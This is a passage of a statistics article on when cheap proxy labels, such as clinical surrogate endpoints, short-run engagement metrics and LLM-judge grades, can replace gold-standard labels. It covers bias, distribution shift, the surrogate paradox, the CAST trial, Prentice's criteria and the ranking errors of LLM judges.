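# When a Cheap Proxy Label Can Replace a Gold-Standard Label Under Distribution Shift

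## What proxy and gold labels are, and what it means to replace one with the other

A gold label is the outcome or verdict an investigator wants to know and treats as the standard of correctness. A proxy label is a cheaper or quicker measurement used in its place. Medical trials, online experiments and language model evaluations all rely on proxies, usually because the gold label arrives too late or costs too much. The substitution succeeds when the proxy leads to the same conclusion the gold label would have.

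In a cancer trial the gold label is overall survival, the time from the start of treatment until death from any cause. Survival data can take years to accumulate, so trialists use earlier signs, such as tumour growth on a scan or a marker in the blood (*Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*). Trial statisticians call such a proxy a surrogate. Outside oncology, a common example of a successful surrogate is LDL cholesterol. Many trials have found that drugs which lower LDL cholesterol usually also lower the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so a new trial can measure cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks (Christensen, Ciani and colleagues, 2023, *Surrogate endpoints*). The US Food and Drug Administration approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic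 Development*.

Online platforms face a similar delay when they change a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. In its standard problem, a platform changes its ranking algorithm, and managers want to predict how many people will use the service daily six months later from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. A large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

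The gold label can also be an expert's judgement. At Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, four auditors spent about a month grading how well legal documents answered search queries, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (relevant). In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade 812 of the same query-document pairs on two days in February. A language model used this way is called a judge, and its grades are proxy labels.

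### Notation

Let Y be the gold label, S the proxy label, and X the other recorded features of a case, such as a patient's age or the text of an answer. In the source population, someone has collected S and Y together and compared them. The target population is where the proxy will be used, and Y is mostly or wholly missing there. We write P for distributions in the source population and Q for distributions in the target population. For example, P(Y | S) is the distribution of the gold label among source cases with a given proxy value, and E_Q[Y] is the average gold label in the target population.

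An analyst who reports E_Q[S] as if it were E_Q[Y] can go wrong because of measurement error or distribution shift. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *proxymate*, a description of Meta's software for checking proxies. Measurement error means that S is an imperfect copy of Y in individual cases. Distribution shift means that the relation between S and Y in the source population may not hold in the target population.

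### Four uses of a proxy

How much measurement error matters depends on what the analyst does with the proxy.

If the only question is whether a treatment affects Y at all, S must change when the treatment changes Y and stay the same when it does not. Formal surrogate criteria in trial statistics start from this requirement. Usually one also wants to know the direction of the effect, and the evidence from online experiments is fairly encouraging. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought it rare for an effect to change sign between the short and the long run, and at Netflix the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 experiments. There are known exceptions. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison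 group. The participants also conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that platforms tend to stop plainly bad treatments early, so the long experiments on record are not a representative sample.

Estimating the size of an effect, or the level of an outcome, is harder. A badging feature at Pinterest raised daily active users by 7% soon after launch but by 2.5% in the longer run, so the early estimate had the right sign but was nearly three times the long-run effect.

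Ranking several options falls somewhere between these, as an invented example shows. In it, experts and two judges each decide what share of the answers from each of four systems is acceptable.

| System | Experts (Y) | Judge 1 (S) | Judge 2 (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| B | 46% | 61% | 61% |
| C | 55% | 70% | 60% |
| D | 61% | 76% | 76% |

Both judges score systems 15 points too high on average. Judge 1's error is the same for every system, so it cancels out of the difference between any two scores. Judge 1 therefore gets the ranking and every gap right, but its individual scores are too high. A buyer who requires at least 60% acceptable answers should take only D, but would also accept B and C based on Judge 1's scores. Judge 2's error varies from 5 points for C to 25 points for A, and it ranks A, the worst system, second. In general, if b_k is the proxy's average error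 on option k, the measured difference between options j and k is off by b_j − b_k. The order reverses when that error has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in size.

Both columns have counterparts in real data. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's grades were almost half a point too high on the 0–2 scale. Yet they ranked fifteen search systems nearly as the auditors' grades did (tau 0.94) when the score depended on how high up the first relevant document came. When the score was the share of all relevant documents that reached the top ten, tau fell to about 0.8. DeepSeek-V3.2, with the simpler of two prompts, had an average error of only 0.08 points, but its ranking on the first score matched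 the auditors' less closely than GPT-5 mini's did (tau 0.83). A small average error clearly did not guarantee a better ranking, though small differences in tau deserve little weight because there were only 46 queries and eight of the fifteen systems were variants of a single algorithm.

Earlier work on search evaluation found much the same combination. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites tau values typically above 0.85, along with grades that are higher than human ones. However, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), drawing on work by Clarke and Dietz, notes that a high tau over a whole leaderboard is less informative about the order at the top, which is where people choose.

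*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports the same problem as Judge 2's. Five current models re-judged 4,000 pairwise contests between nine chat systems, and each contest also had a human vote. Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems 10 points higher than the voters did and Alibaba's 19 points lower. Agreement with the human ranking ranged from a tau of 0.89 (two of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order) down to 0.17 (fifteen pairs). GPT-6 Luna had the lowest agreement, possibly because it ran with its reasoning turned off.

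The remaining use is to label single cases, either because each case matters (this patient, this flagged post) or because the labels will train a model. Correct averages are of little help here. In the invented table, experts accept 40 of system A's answers in every hundred and Judge 1 accepts 55. At least 15 of Judge 1's verdicts must be wrong, and as many as 95 could be. The two judges that best reproduced the voters' ranking in Han and Kim's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with individual votes only modestly better than chance, with Cohen's kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Part of the disagreement must come from the voters, since each contest had only one vote from one user. How far to trust such a gold label is a separate problem.

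### Bias, variance and coverage

Errors in individual labels affect both the bias and the variance of an estimate. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate from many repetitions of the study. Variance measures how widely those estimates scatter around their average. More data reduces variance but does not change bias. The mean squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy, is the variance plus the square of the bias.

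System A's true acceptance rate is 40%. Labeling more answers can shrink Judge 1's variance to almost nothing, but its 15-point bias keeps its squared error from falling below 15² = 225. The squared error of an expert sample of n answers is about 2,400/n, so eleven expert verdicts (218) estimate system A's acceptance rate better than a million verdicts from Judge 1. For ranking A against B, however, Judge 1 is the better choice. Experts would need to mark about 520 answers from each system to shrink the margin of error to the six-point gap. Judge 1 needs about as many, but its verdicts cost almost nothing.

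A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, commonly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of the variance. Coverage is how often intervals built this way contain the true value over repeated studies, and for a 95% interval it should be 95 times in 100. The formula accounts only for variance, so more proxy data narrows the interval without correcting the judge's systematic error. If Judge 1 marks 100 of system A's answers, the interval will run from roughly 45% to 65%, and such intervals contain the true 40% about 13 times in 100. With 10,000 answers, the interval is two points wide and practically never contains it. Fifty expert verdicts give a valid interval, but it runs from about 26% to 54%, which is too wide to separate most of the systems in the table. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered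 Inference* (2026) starts from this dilemma.

Real judges show both properties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors on a yes-or-no question of relevance. On one collection, Gemma-3-4B marked 38% of passages too high and 4% too low, and errors that lean one way do not average out. Judges can also have lower variance than people. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner in the human vote. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably favored that winner on 22 pairs, while it took 50 or more human votes to do the same on eight. Opus 5.5 did not reliably favor the winner of the human vote on eight pairs at any sample size tried, and more of its verdicts would probably not have helped.

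Platforms have the same problem when they use short-run surrogates. Participants told Sigerson and colleagues that intervals for a predicted long-run effect are often much narrower than intervals from the long-run metric itself. A predicted outcome varies less from user to user than the real one, especially when the short-run signals explain little of it, and this shrinks the standard error. The narrow interval also does not account for bias in the prediction model.

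### Three ways a population can change

Everything described so far can happen within one population. Moving from a source population to a target population adds new ways to fail, and what an analyst can carry over depends on which of them occurs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the standard definitions.

- Covariate shift: the mix of cases changes, Q(X) ≠ P(X), while the gold label keeps its distribution given the features, Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). Example: Twitter doubled its length limit in 2017, so posts grew longer, but length did not make a post more or less favourable to a politician.
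- Label shift: the frequency of each gold label changes, Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), while cases with a given gold label look as they did before, Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y), and likewise for S. Example: an outbreak raises the share of infected people, and infection looks the same in a blood test as it always did.
- A change in the relation itself: Q(Y | S, X) ≠ P(Y | S, X). Example: a team that knows its seven-day engagement figure predicts retention starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the figure rises without the loyalty that used to go with it.

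Concept shift is the machine learning term for a change in the relation between features and the gold label. The notification example comes from Sigerson and colleagues, whose participants called it metric gaming.

Label shift can make estimates based on a proxy badly wrong even when the proxy's error rates stay the same. Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of infected people (its true-positive rate) and 10% of uninfected people (its false-positive rate). In a source population where half the people are infected, half test positive, so an analyst who checked the test only there would find no bias in using the share of positive tests to estimate the infection rate. In a target population where 10% are infected, 18% test positive, nearly double the true rate. The chance that a person who tests positive is infected also falls, from 90% in the source population to 50% in the target population.

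Covariate shift leaves P(Y | X) unchanged but can still change P(Y | S), because a proxy S generally keeps only part of the information in X. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives examples in which losing information destroys the stable relation. If a given marker level indicates a higher risk in old patients than in young ones, the same level indicates a higher average risk in an older target population.

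### Valid for what, and where

Asking whether a proxy is valid therefore requires specifying a use and a population. The proxy is valid for that use in that population if the conclusions the use calls for, when drawn from S, match those that Y would have given, to the accuracy the use requires. Whether the same proxy is valid can change with the use or the population.

Darmon and colleagues give an example of each. A financial risk team wanted to know how product changes affected nonpayment, which takes more than 60 days to become clear. The team had a model that predicted nonpayment immediately. Its predictions for individual cases were too noisy to pass the checks. But across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the effect on the prediction had the same sign as the effect on actual nonpayment 23 times, and the two effects fit a straight line to within sampling noise (Meta altered the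 published figures slightly for confidentiality). The team now uses the prediction to decide whether to make a change and waits for the real outcome when it needs a precise effect size.

The other case concerned scams on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled accounts from a review queue, where suspicious accounts were heavily over-represented, and one of three candidate proxies agreed strongly with their labels there. After the analysts reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the three proxies caught only 17%, 32% and 30% of scams, and Meta rejected them all. The share of accounts that the experts labelled as scams also fell, from 31.9% in the queue to 3.0% after reweighting, though the second figure is uncertain because a few cases carried very large weights.

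Drug regulators apply the same principle. In its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA lists each surrogate with a disease, a patient population, a type of approval and a drug mechanism, and warns developers not to assume that a surrogate suitable in one clinical setting will suit another. For example, the FDA accepts bone mineral density as the main endpoint for an osteoporosis drug in men, but only after the drug has proved effective in postmenopausal women, as measured by new vertebral fractures. In *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms*, Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues (2024) likewise call for proof in each disease and each therapeutic setting.

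## Why correlation and agreement with the gold label are not enough

A proxy S can track the gold label Y closely and still give the wrong sign for a drug's effect on Y or for the difference in Y between two systems. People usually justify a proxy by showing that patients with a better marker live longer, or that a judge agrees with the experts nine times in ten. Both facts describe how S and Y vary together across cases already examined. Decisions usually depend on other facts, such as what happens to Y when a drug changes S, or whether the system with the higher S also has the higher Y.

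### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case comes from cardiology. Some people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and they have a higher risk of sudden death. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress the extra beats, but nobody knew whether this saved lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes a trial designed to find out. After a pilot study of 500 patients, the trial began enrolling in 1987. It took patients who had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder and no symptoms or only mild ones. Each patient first took the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, were then randomised to drug or placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved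 the surrogate, the extra beats, in every patient who was randomised.

*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results through March 1989. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 had responded to a drug and entered the comparison. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The drugs were expected to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

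The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). Heart conditions other than arrhythmia accounted for part of the excess, killing 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused harm. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and stopped early again because more patients were dying on moricizine than on placebo.

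The extra beats did mark out patients at higher risk. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that a drug of this kind had won approval on that basis. The mistake was to use the risk among people who had extra beats to predict what would happen when a drug removed those beats.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, and let S be the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both. The average causal effect of T on Y is the average outcome if everyone were treated minus the average if nobody were. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) uses a strict definition, in which T has a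 positive average causal effect on S, and S has a positive average causal effect on Y, not just a correlation with it, but T has a negative average causal effect on Y.

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele described three ways that this, or a looser version of it, can happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists them as questions to ask about any prospective surrogate.

A surrogate can mislead when the treatment also harms the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose each extra point of the surrogate S adds one point to the outcome Y. A drug raises S by one point, but a side effect takes two points off Y, so patients end up one point worse. The correlation between S and Y within each arm of the trial can still be almost perfect, because the side effect lowers Y by the same amount for every treated patient. Chemotherapy, for example, can slow a tumour over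 six months and also damage the heart and kidneys. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* adds that if the risk of lethal toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, a larger gain in the surrogate can still predict a larger gain in survival. If toxicity rises in step with the benefit, a larger gain in the surrogate may bring no gain in survival.

The association between a surrogate and an outcome may be due to confounding, where a third factor affects both. Take an invented population, half robust and half frail. Without treatment, 90% of the robust and 10% of the frail have a good marker. Robust patients survive 90% of the time with a bad marker and 85% with a good one, while frail patients survive 50% and 45% of the time, so a good marker lowers survival by five percentage points in both groups. Yet across the untreated population, 81% of those with a good marker survive, compared with 54% of those with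 a bad one, because most people with a good marker are robust. A drug that gives everyone a good marker lowers overall survival from 67.5% to 65%.

Finally, a treatment may improve the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome only in others. Suppose a drug turns a bad marker good in 60 of 100 patients, but the marker has no effect on their survival. In the other 40, the drug turns a good marker bad, and a good marker raises their chance of survival by 50 percentage points. The drug increases the share of good markers by 20 points, and giving everyone a good marker instead of a bad one would raise average survival by 20 points, yet the drug lowers survival by 20 points. This happens without confounding, and the drug affects survival only through the marker.

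### Conditions that exclude the paradox

VanderWeele also gave conditions that together rule out the paradox, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) restates them. Let W stand for all the characteristics that affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

- E[Y | T, S, W] does not fall when T goes from 0 to 1. Among patients of the same type with the same surrogate value, the treated do at least as well on average, so there is no net direct harm.
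- E[Y | T, S, W] does not fall when S rises. Among patients of the same type in the same arm, a better surrogate never goes with a worse average outcome. Comparing like with like removes the confounding.
- P(S > s | T, W) does not fall when T goes from 0 to 1, for any value s. The treatment shifts the surrogate upwards in every type of patient, and not merely on average.

The marker that harms robust and frail patients alike violates the condition on S. The drug that spoils the marker in 40 patients violates the condition on P(S > s | T, W). These conditions are demanding, and a treatment can violate one and still do good overall. A larger difficulty is that W includes unmeasured characteristics, so we cannot tell from the data whether the conditions hold. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* therefore treats this as a matter of judgement. An investigator who answers "probably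 not" to all three questions may have more confidence in the surrogate.

Wu, He and Geng proposed conditions in 2011 that involve only observable quantities. Write f(s, t) for the average outcome among patients with surrogate value s in arm t. They require f to rise with s in at least one arm, and f(s, 1) to be at least f(s, 0) at every s. To see why this works, take the case where f rises with s in the treated arm and split the treatment's effect on Y into two sums:

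Σ [f(s, 1) − f(s, 0)] P(S = s | T = 0) + Σ f(s, 1) [P(S = s | T = 1) − P(S = s | T = 0)]

The left-hand sum compares treated and control patients at the same surrogate value, and it cannot be negative if treated patients do at least as well as controls at each value. The right-hand sum is what patients gain from the change in the surrogate. It cannot be negative if f(s, 1) rises with s and the treatment shifts the whole distribution of S upwards.

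f(s, 1) and f(s, 0) are averages of the gold outcome, so anyone who can check these conditions has Y for both arms and can measure directly whether the treatment helped. In practice, the conditions are useful in later trials of similar treatments, where someone has to argue that they still hold.

More recent methods still need such an argument. In *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) compute the probability that a random treated patient does better than a random control, once on Y and once on S. They accept the surrogate if the two probabilities are close enough, but they still need separate assumptions to avoid the paradox. Prentice's criteria, the classic test for a surrogate, do not exclude the paradox either.

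A treatment can also harm some individuals even when the paradox is ruled out on average. Ma and colleagues give the example of warfarin, which is very effective at preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but causes serious bleeding in some of them. They also construct a case in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate harms nobody. The treatment improves the outcome by three percentage points on average, but 23.5% of people are worse off because of it. This harm matters a great deal when choosing a treatment for one patient, though little when only the average effect is of interest.

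### Agreement rates and judge bias

When a judge compares language models, switching from one model to another plays much the same role as giving a drug. The usual evidence for a judge is its agreement rate, the share of cases in which its verdict matches the gold label. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how little this rate guarantees. The paper's results cover any yes-or-no proxy, including verdicts from crowdworkers.

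Let b be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct. The judge's bias, meaning its average score for the model minus b, is

bias = FPR × (1 − b) − (1 − TPR) × b

The left-hand product is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the right-hand product is the share it wrongly rejects. Agreement depends on the same two quantities but adds them together:

agreement = 1 − [FPR × (1 − b) + (1 − TPR) × b]

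If the judge agrees with the gold label at rate r, its errors make up 1 − r of all cases, but the bias depends on how many are wrong acceptances and how many are wrong rejections. The judge's score for the model is too high by 1 − r if every error is a wrong acceptance, and too low by 1 − r if every error is a wrong rejection. Dorner and colleagues prove that the upward bias is possible whenever b, the model's accuracy under the gold label, is at most r, and the downward bias whenever 1 − b is at most r.

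Suppose we compare two models on 100 questions each, and the judge agrees with the gold label on 90 of each model's answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 80 | 85 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects | 0 | 10 |
| Agreement with the gold label | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's score | 90 | 75 |

Model B is five points better, but the judge scores it fifteen points lower. An agreement rate of r guarantees the right order only if the two models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points here. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and guaranteeing the right order at a gap of two points would require agreement above 99% for each model.

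A judge can agree with the experts often even if its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are safe. If 95% of a model's outputs are safe, a judge that calls every output safe agrees with the experts 95% of the time.

### When the judge is weaker than the models it grades

The invented example is a worst case because the judge's errors all go one way for model A and the other way for model B. Dorner and colleagues describe an ordinary situation where the result is just as bad: a judge grades models that are better than itself.

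Suppose a judge grades models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and the judge is right on 80% of the questions. Every model gets those questions right too, plus some that the judge gets wrong. All models therefore receive full marks on the questions the judge answers correctly. On the rest, a model loses the point when it is right and gains it when it repeats the judge's mistake. A model with true accuracy b scores 1 − (b − 0.80). Models that are truly 85%, 90% and 95% accurate score 95%, 90% and 85%, which reverses their ranking. The judge's agreement with the gold label is 80% for all three, so a constant agreement rate across models does not prevent this reversal.

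Real models improve somewhat less neatly than this, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that when one classifier beats another on real data, it also gets right most of what the weaker one got right. The effect is also weaker when there are more than two possible answers, because a judge and a candidate can give different wrong answers, in which case the candidate correctly loses the point.

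They illustrate the problem with two exercises on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In the first, GPT-4, which answers 84% of the questions correctly, supplied the labels used to grade Claude Sonnet and several versions of it that were artificially improved by correcting some of its wrong answers. In the second, Llama-3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the top ten models in a public MMLU ranking from July 2024. The judge's labels badly distorted the true order in both exercises, though they did not completely reverse it for the ten real models. All of these models are now old, but the argument applies whenever people use an existing model to grade a new and better one.

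### Length and self-preference

An error that favours certain kinds of answer will also favour the models that produce them. According to Google's guidance on auditing judges, as reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score related models more highly.

The evidence on length is more mixed than that warning suggests. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* reports that in 22 content tasks, the answers its judges picked were shorter than the rejected ones in 17 and longer in 5. For newsletter copy, the picked answers averaged 627 tokens (word fragments) and the rejected ones 1,368, while for executive summaries the averages were 3,287 and 2,698. Fronset is a vendor describing its own benchmark, and without gold labels we cannot tell whether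 its judges were biased or had good reason to prefer concise newsletters. Still, the results suggest that a length correction estimated on one task may adjust scores in the wrong direction on another.

Self-preference looks like the more serious problem for comparisons between developers, and greater capability does not seem to reduce it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models showed no less self-preference and sometimes more.

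The size of self-preference varies, however. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared the scores that models trained to have different characters gave the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Stories are a narrow test, though, and in Han and Kim's data Claude Opus 5.5 added a sizeable ten points to Anthropic's systems. Self-preference seems to be common but to differ too much between judges and tasks for anyone to assume a standard correction.

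### When strong agreement is informative

All these failures require errors that differ between the options compared, as Dorner and colleagues acknowledge. Even when the biases differ, enough data will produce the correct ranking as long as each model's bias is smaller than half the narrowest gap between true scores. If the closest two models are five points apart, a bias of less than 2.5 points in either direction won't change the ranking.

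Similar error rates across models are also enough for a judge to rank them correctly. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR for every model, its average score for a model is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × b, which rises with b whenever the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose TPR is 95% and FPR is 20% for both models in the table above. Agreement is then about 92% for A and 93% for B, barely higher than before, but the judge scores A at 80% and B at 83.75%. The order is right, although the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3.75.

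Under those conditions high agreement helps, because fewer errors mean a larger difference between TPR and FPR and so a clearer separation between models. But a single agreement rate pooled over all models cannot establish that TPR and FPR are similar across them. Similar rates are plausible for two versions of the same model with answers of similar length, but not for a new model from the judge's own developer or one more capable than the judge. Collecting gold labels for each model and computing its TPR and FPR separately would test this directly. In the invented example, it would show that the judge accepts 10 of A's 20 wrong answers and none of B's 15.

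## Criteria for a valid surrogate within a single trial

A trial that records the treatment T, the surrogate S and the gold outcome Y for the same patients offers better evidence than a correlation between S and Y alone. Statisticians have proposed several criteria for using such a trial to decide whether later trials could measure only S. Most of these criteria either build on a definition from 1989 or were proposed as alternatives to it.

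### Prentice's definition and criteria

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate must provide a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint, which is the usual trial term for the gold outcome. In symbols,

P(S | T) = P(S) if and only if P(Y | T) = P(Y)

S is a surrogate for Y if the treatment T changes the distribution of S exactly when it changes the distribution of Y. S is therefore a surrogate only with respect to a particular treatment. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) allows one exception, where S and Y are the same measurement on different scales.

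One trial gives only one effect on S and one effect on Y, so nobody can check an "if and only if" from it directly. Prentice therefore offered criteria that an analyst can apply to the data of a single trial. Later authors usually list four:

- P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y). The treatment affects the gold outcome.
- P(S | T) ≠ P(S). The treatment affects the surrogate.
- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). The surrogate predicts the gold outcome.
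- P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S). Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated and control patients have the same distribution of outcomes.

The three inequalities call for ordinary significance tests. The equality carries the weight. Prentice described it as the surrogate "capturing" the relation between treatment and outcome, and the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin later called it statistical surrogacy. To see what it achieves, write the outcome in each arm as an average over surrogate values:

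P(Y | T) = Σ P(Y | S = s, T) P(S = s | T) = Σ P(Y | S = s) P(S = s | T)

The left-hand step always holds, and the right-hand step uses statistical surrogacy. In the final sum, T appears only in the distribution of S, so a treatment that does not change S cannot change Y.

*The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) describes such a failure with gamma-interferon, a treatment for chronic granulomatous disease, in which white blood cells cannot kill certain microbes. The drug cut the rate of recurrent serious infections to about a third. It had no effect on bacterial killing or on the production of superoxide, a chemical involved in that killing, so anyone relying on these laboratory measures would have abandoned a useful drug.

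The requirement that the treatment affect Y is awkward in practice because it excludes every trial without a significant result. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) applied the criteria to five sets of trial data in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, and at least one of the three inequalities failed in four of them. One of the four was a schizophrenia trial that compared the same daily dose of a drug taken once or twice a day, so a difference would have been surprising. Buyse and Molenberghs suggest relaxing the requirement.

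### Why a non-significant test does not establish statistical surrogacy

Heller (2015), in *An Initial Evaluation of a Surrogate Endpoint*, calls statistical surrogacy the most difficult criterion to evaluate because it is a null hypothesis. A significance test can reject it, but failure to reject may only mean that the trial was too small.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration. The gold outcome was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after one year, and the candidate surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon was harmful. After a year, 47 of 87 patients on the drug had lost at least three lines, against 39 of 103 on placebo. The odds of this loss were 47 to 40 on the drug and 39 to 64 on placebo, an odds ratio of 1.93. The odds ratio for the surrogate at six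 months was 2.01. Both effects were significant, and the surrogate strongly predicted the outcome, so all three inequalities held.

To check statistical surrogacy, we compare the arms among patients with the same six-month result.

| Six-month result | Lost three lines by one year, placebo | Lost three lines by one year, interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Had not lost two lines | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
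| Had lost two lines | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

After adjustment for the surrogate, the odds ratio between treatment and outcome fell to 1.44, which is not significantly different from 1 (p = 0.34). This doesn't establish that the surrogate is valid, because the reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.0 for the adjusted odds ratio. That interval includes both 1, which would mean the surrogate captures the whole effect, and 1.93, which would mean it captures none of it.

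Much larger samples do not always solve the problem. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) analyzes an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Chen hid most of the purchase data and estimated the campaign's effect on purchases from earlier signals, assuming statistical surrogacy. The estimate was off by 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A diagnostic test for this kind of error detected it in only 11% of random splits of the data. The same test did detect a violation of surrogacy in an advertising experiment with 14 million users.

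The adjusted effect can also mislead because it averages over surrogate values. If the treatment helps patients with a low S and harms patients with a high S, the average may be zero even though statistical surrogacy fails at every value. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore test whether the treatment effect varies with S before looking at the average.

Researchers still use the four criteria within one trial. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, for example, used them to test whether survival without relapse or progression at two and three years is a valid surrogate for overall survival at five years. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. The eye trial suggests a narrower role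 for them, in which a significant adjusted effect is good evidence against a surrogate, but a non-significant one is weak evidence either way unless its confidence interval is narrow.

### Berger's objection

Suppose we know that statistical surrogacy holds. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, shows that this alone guarantees only that a drug that affects Y also affects S. A drug company that finds a significant effect on S wants to make the opposite inference, that the drug also affects Y. The entry *Prentice Criteria* in the Encyclopedia of Cancer (2011) states that the criteria were developed to justify this inference from S to Y.

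When S has just two values, statistical surrogacy gives a simple formula for the effect on the outcome:

effect on Y = [P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × [P(S = 1 | T = 1) − P(S = 1 | T = 0)]

The right-hand bracket is the effect on S, and the left-hand bracket is how much the outcome differs between surrogate values, which is zero if S does not predict Y. For a two-valued surrogate, it is therefore enough to add the criterion that S predicts Y, but the effect on Y is usually still much smaller than the effect on S. If a drug raises the share of patients with a good marker by 20 percentage points, and the survival rate is 5 points higher among patients with a good marker, survival rises by one point.

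When a surrogate can take three or more values, predicting the outcome is no longer enough to make it valid. Buyse and Molenberghs describe an artificial trial with 500 patients in each arm, in which a higher surrogate level means a higher risk.

| Surrogate level | Risk of the event in both arms | Control patients | Treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 100 |
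| 2 | 80% | 150 | 250 |

Statistical surrogacy holds exactly, S strongly predicts Y, and the treatment changes S a great deal. Yet each arm has 280 events, because the treatment moves 100 patients from the middle level of S to the lowest and another 100 from the middle to the highest, and the gains cancel the losses.

A small change to the numbers produces the surrogate paradox. If the risk at the middle level is 40% and the treated patients number 160, 100 and 240 across the three levels, the average surrogate level improves from 1.20 to 1.16, but events rise from 250 to 264.

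The further conditions needed depend on the conclusion. We can infer some effect on Y only if the change in S alters the average risk of the outcome. According to Weir and Taylor's *Informed decision-making* (2022), Prentice's own paper imposed this condition, although the usual list of four criteria omits it. We can infer that the drug helps if a better S goes with a lower risk and the drug improves the whole distribution of S, as Wu, He and Geng argue. A later trial that measures only S can test whether the drug improves S, but not how S relates to risk.

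### Proportion explained, relative effect and adjusted association

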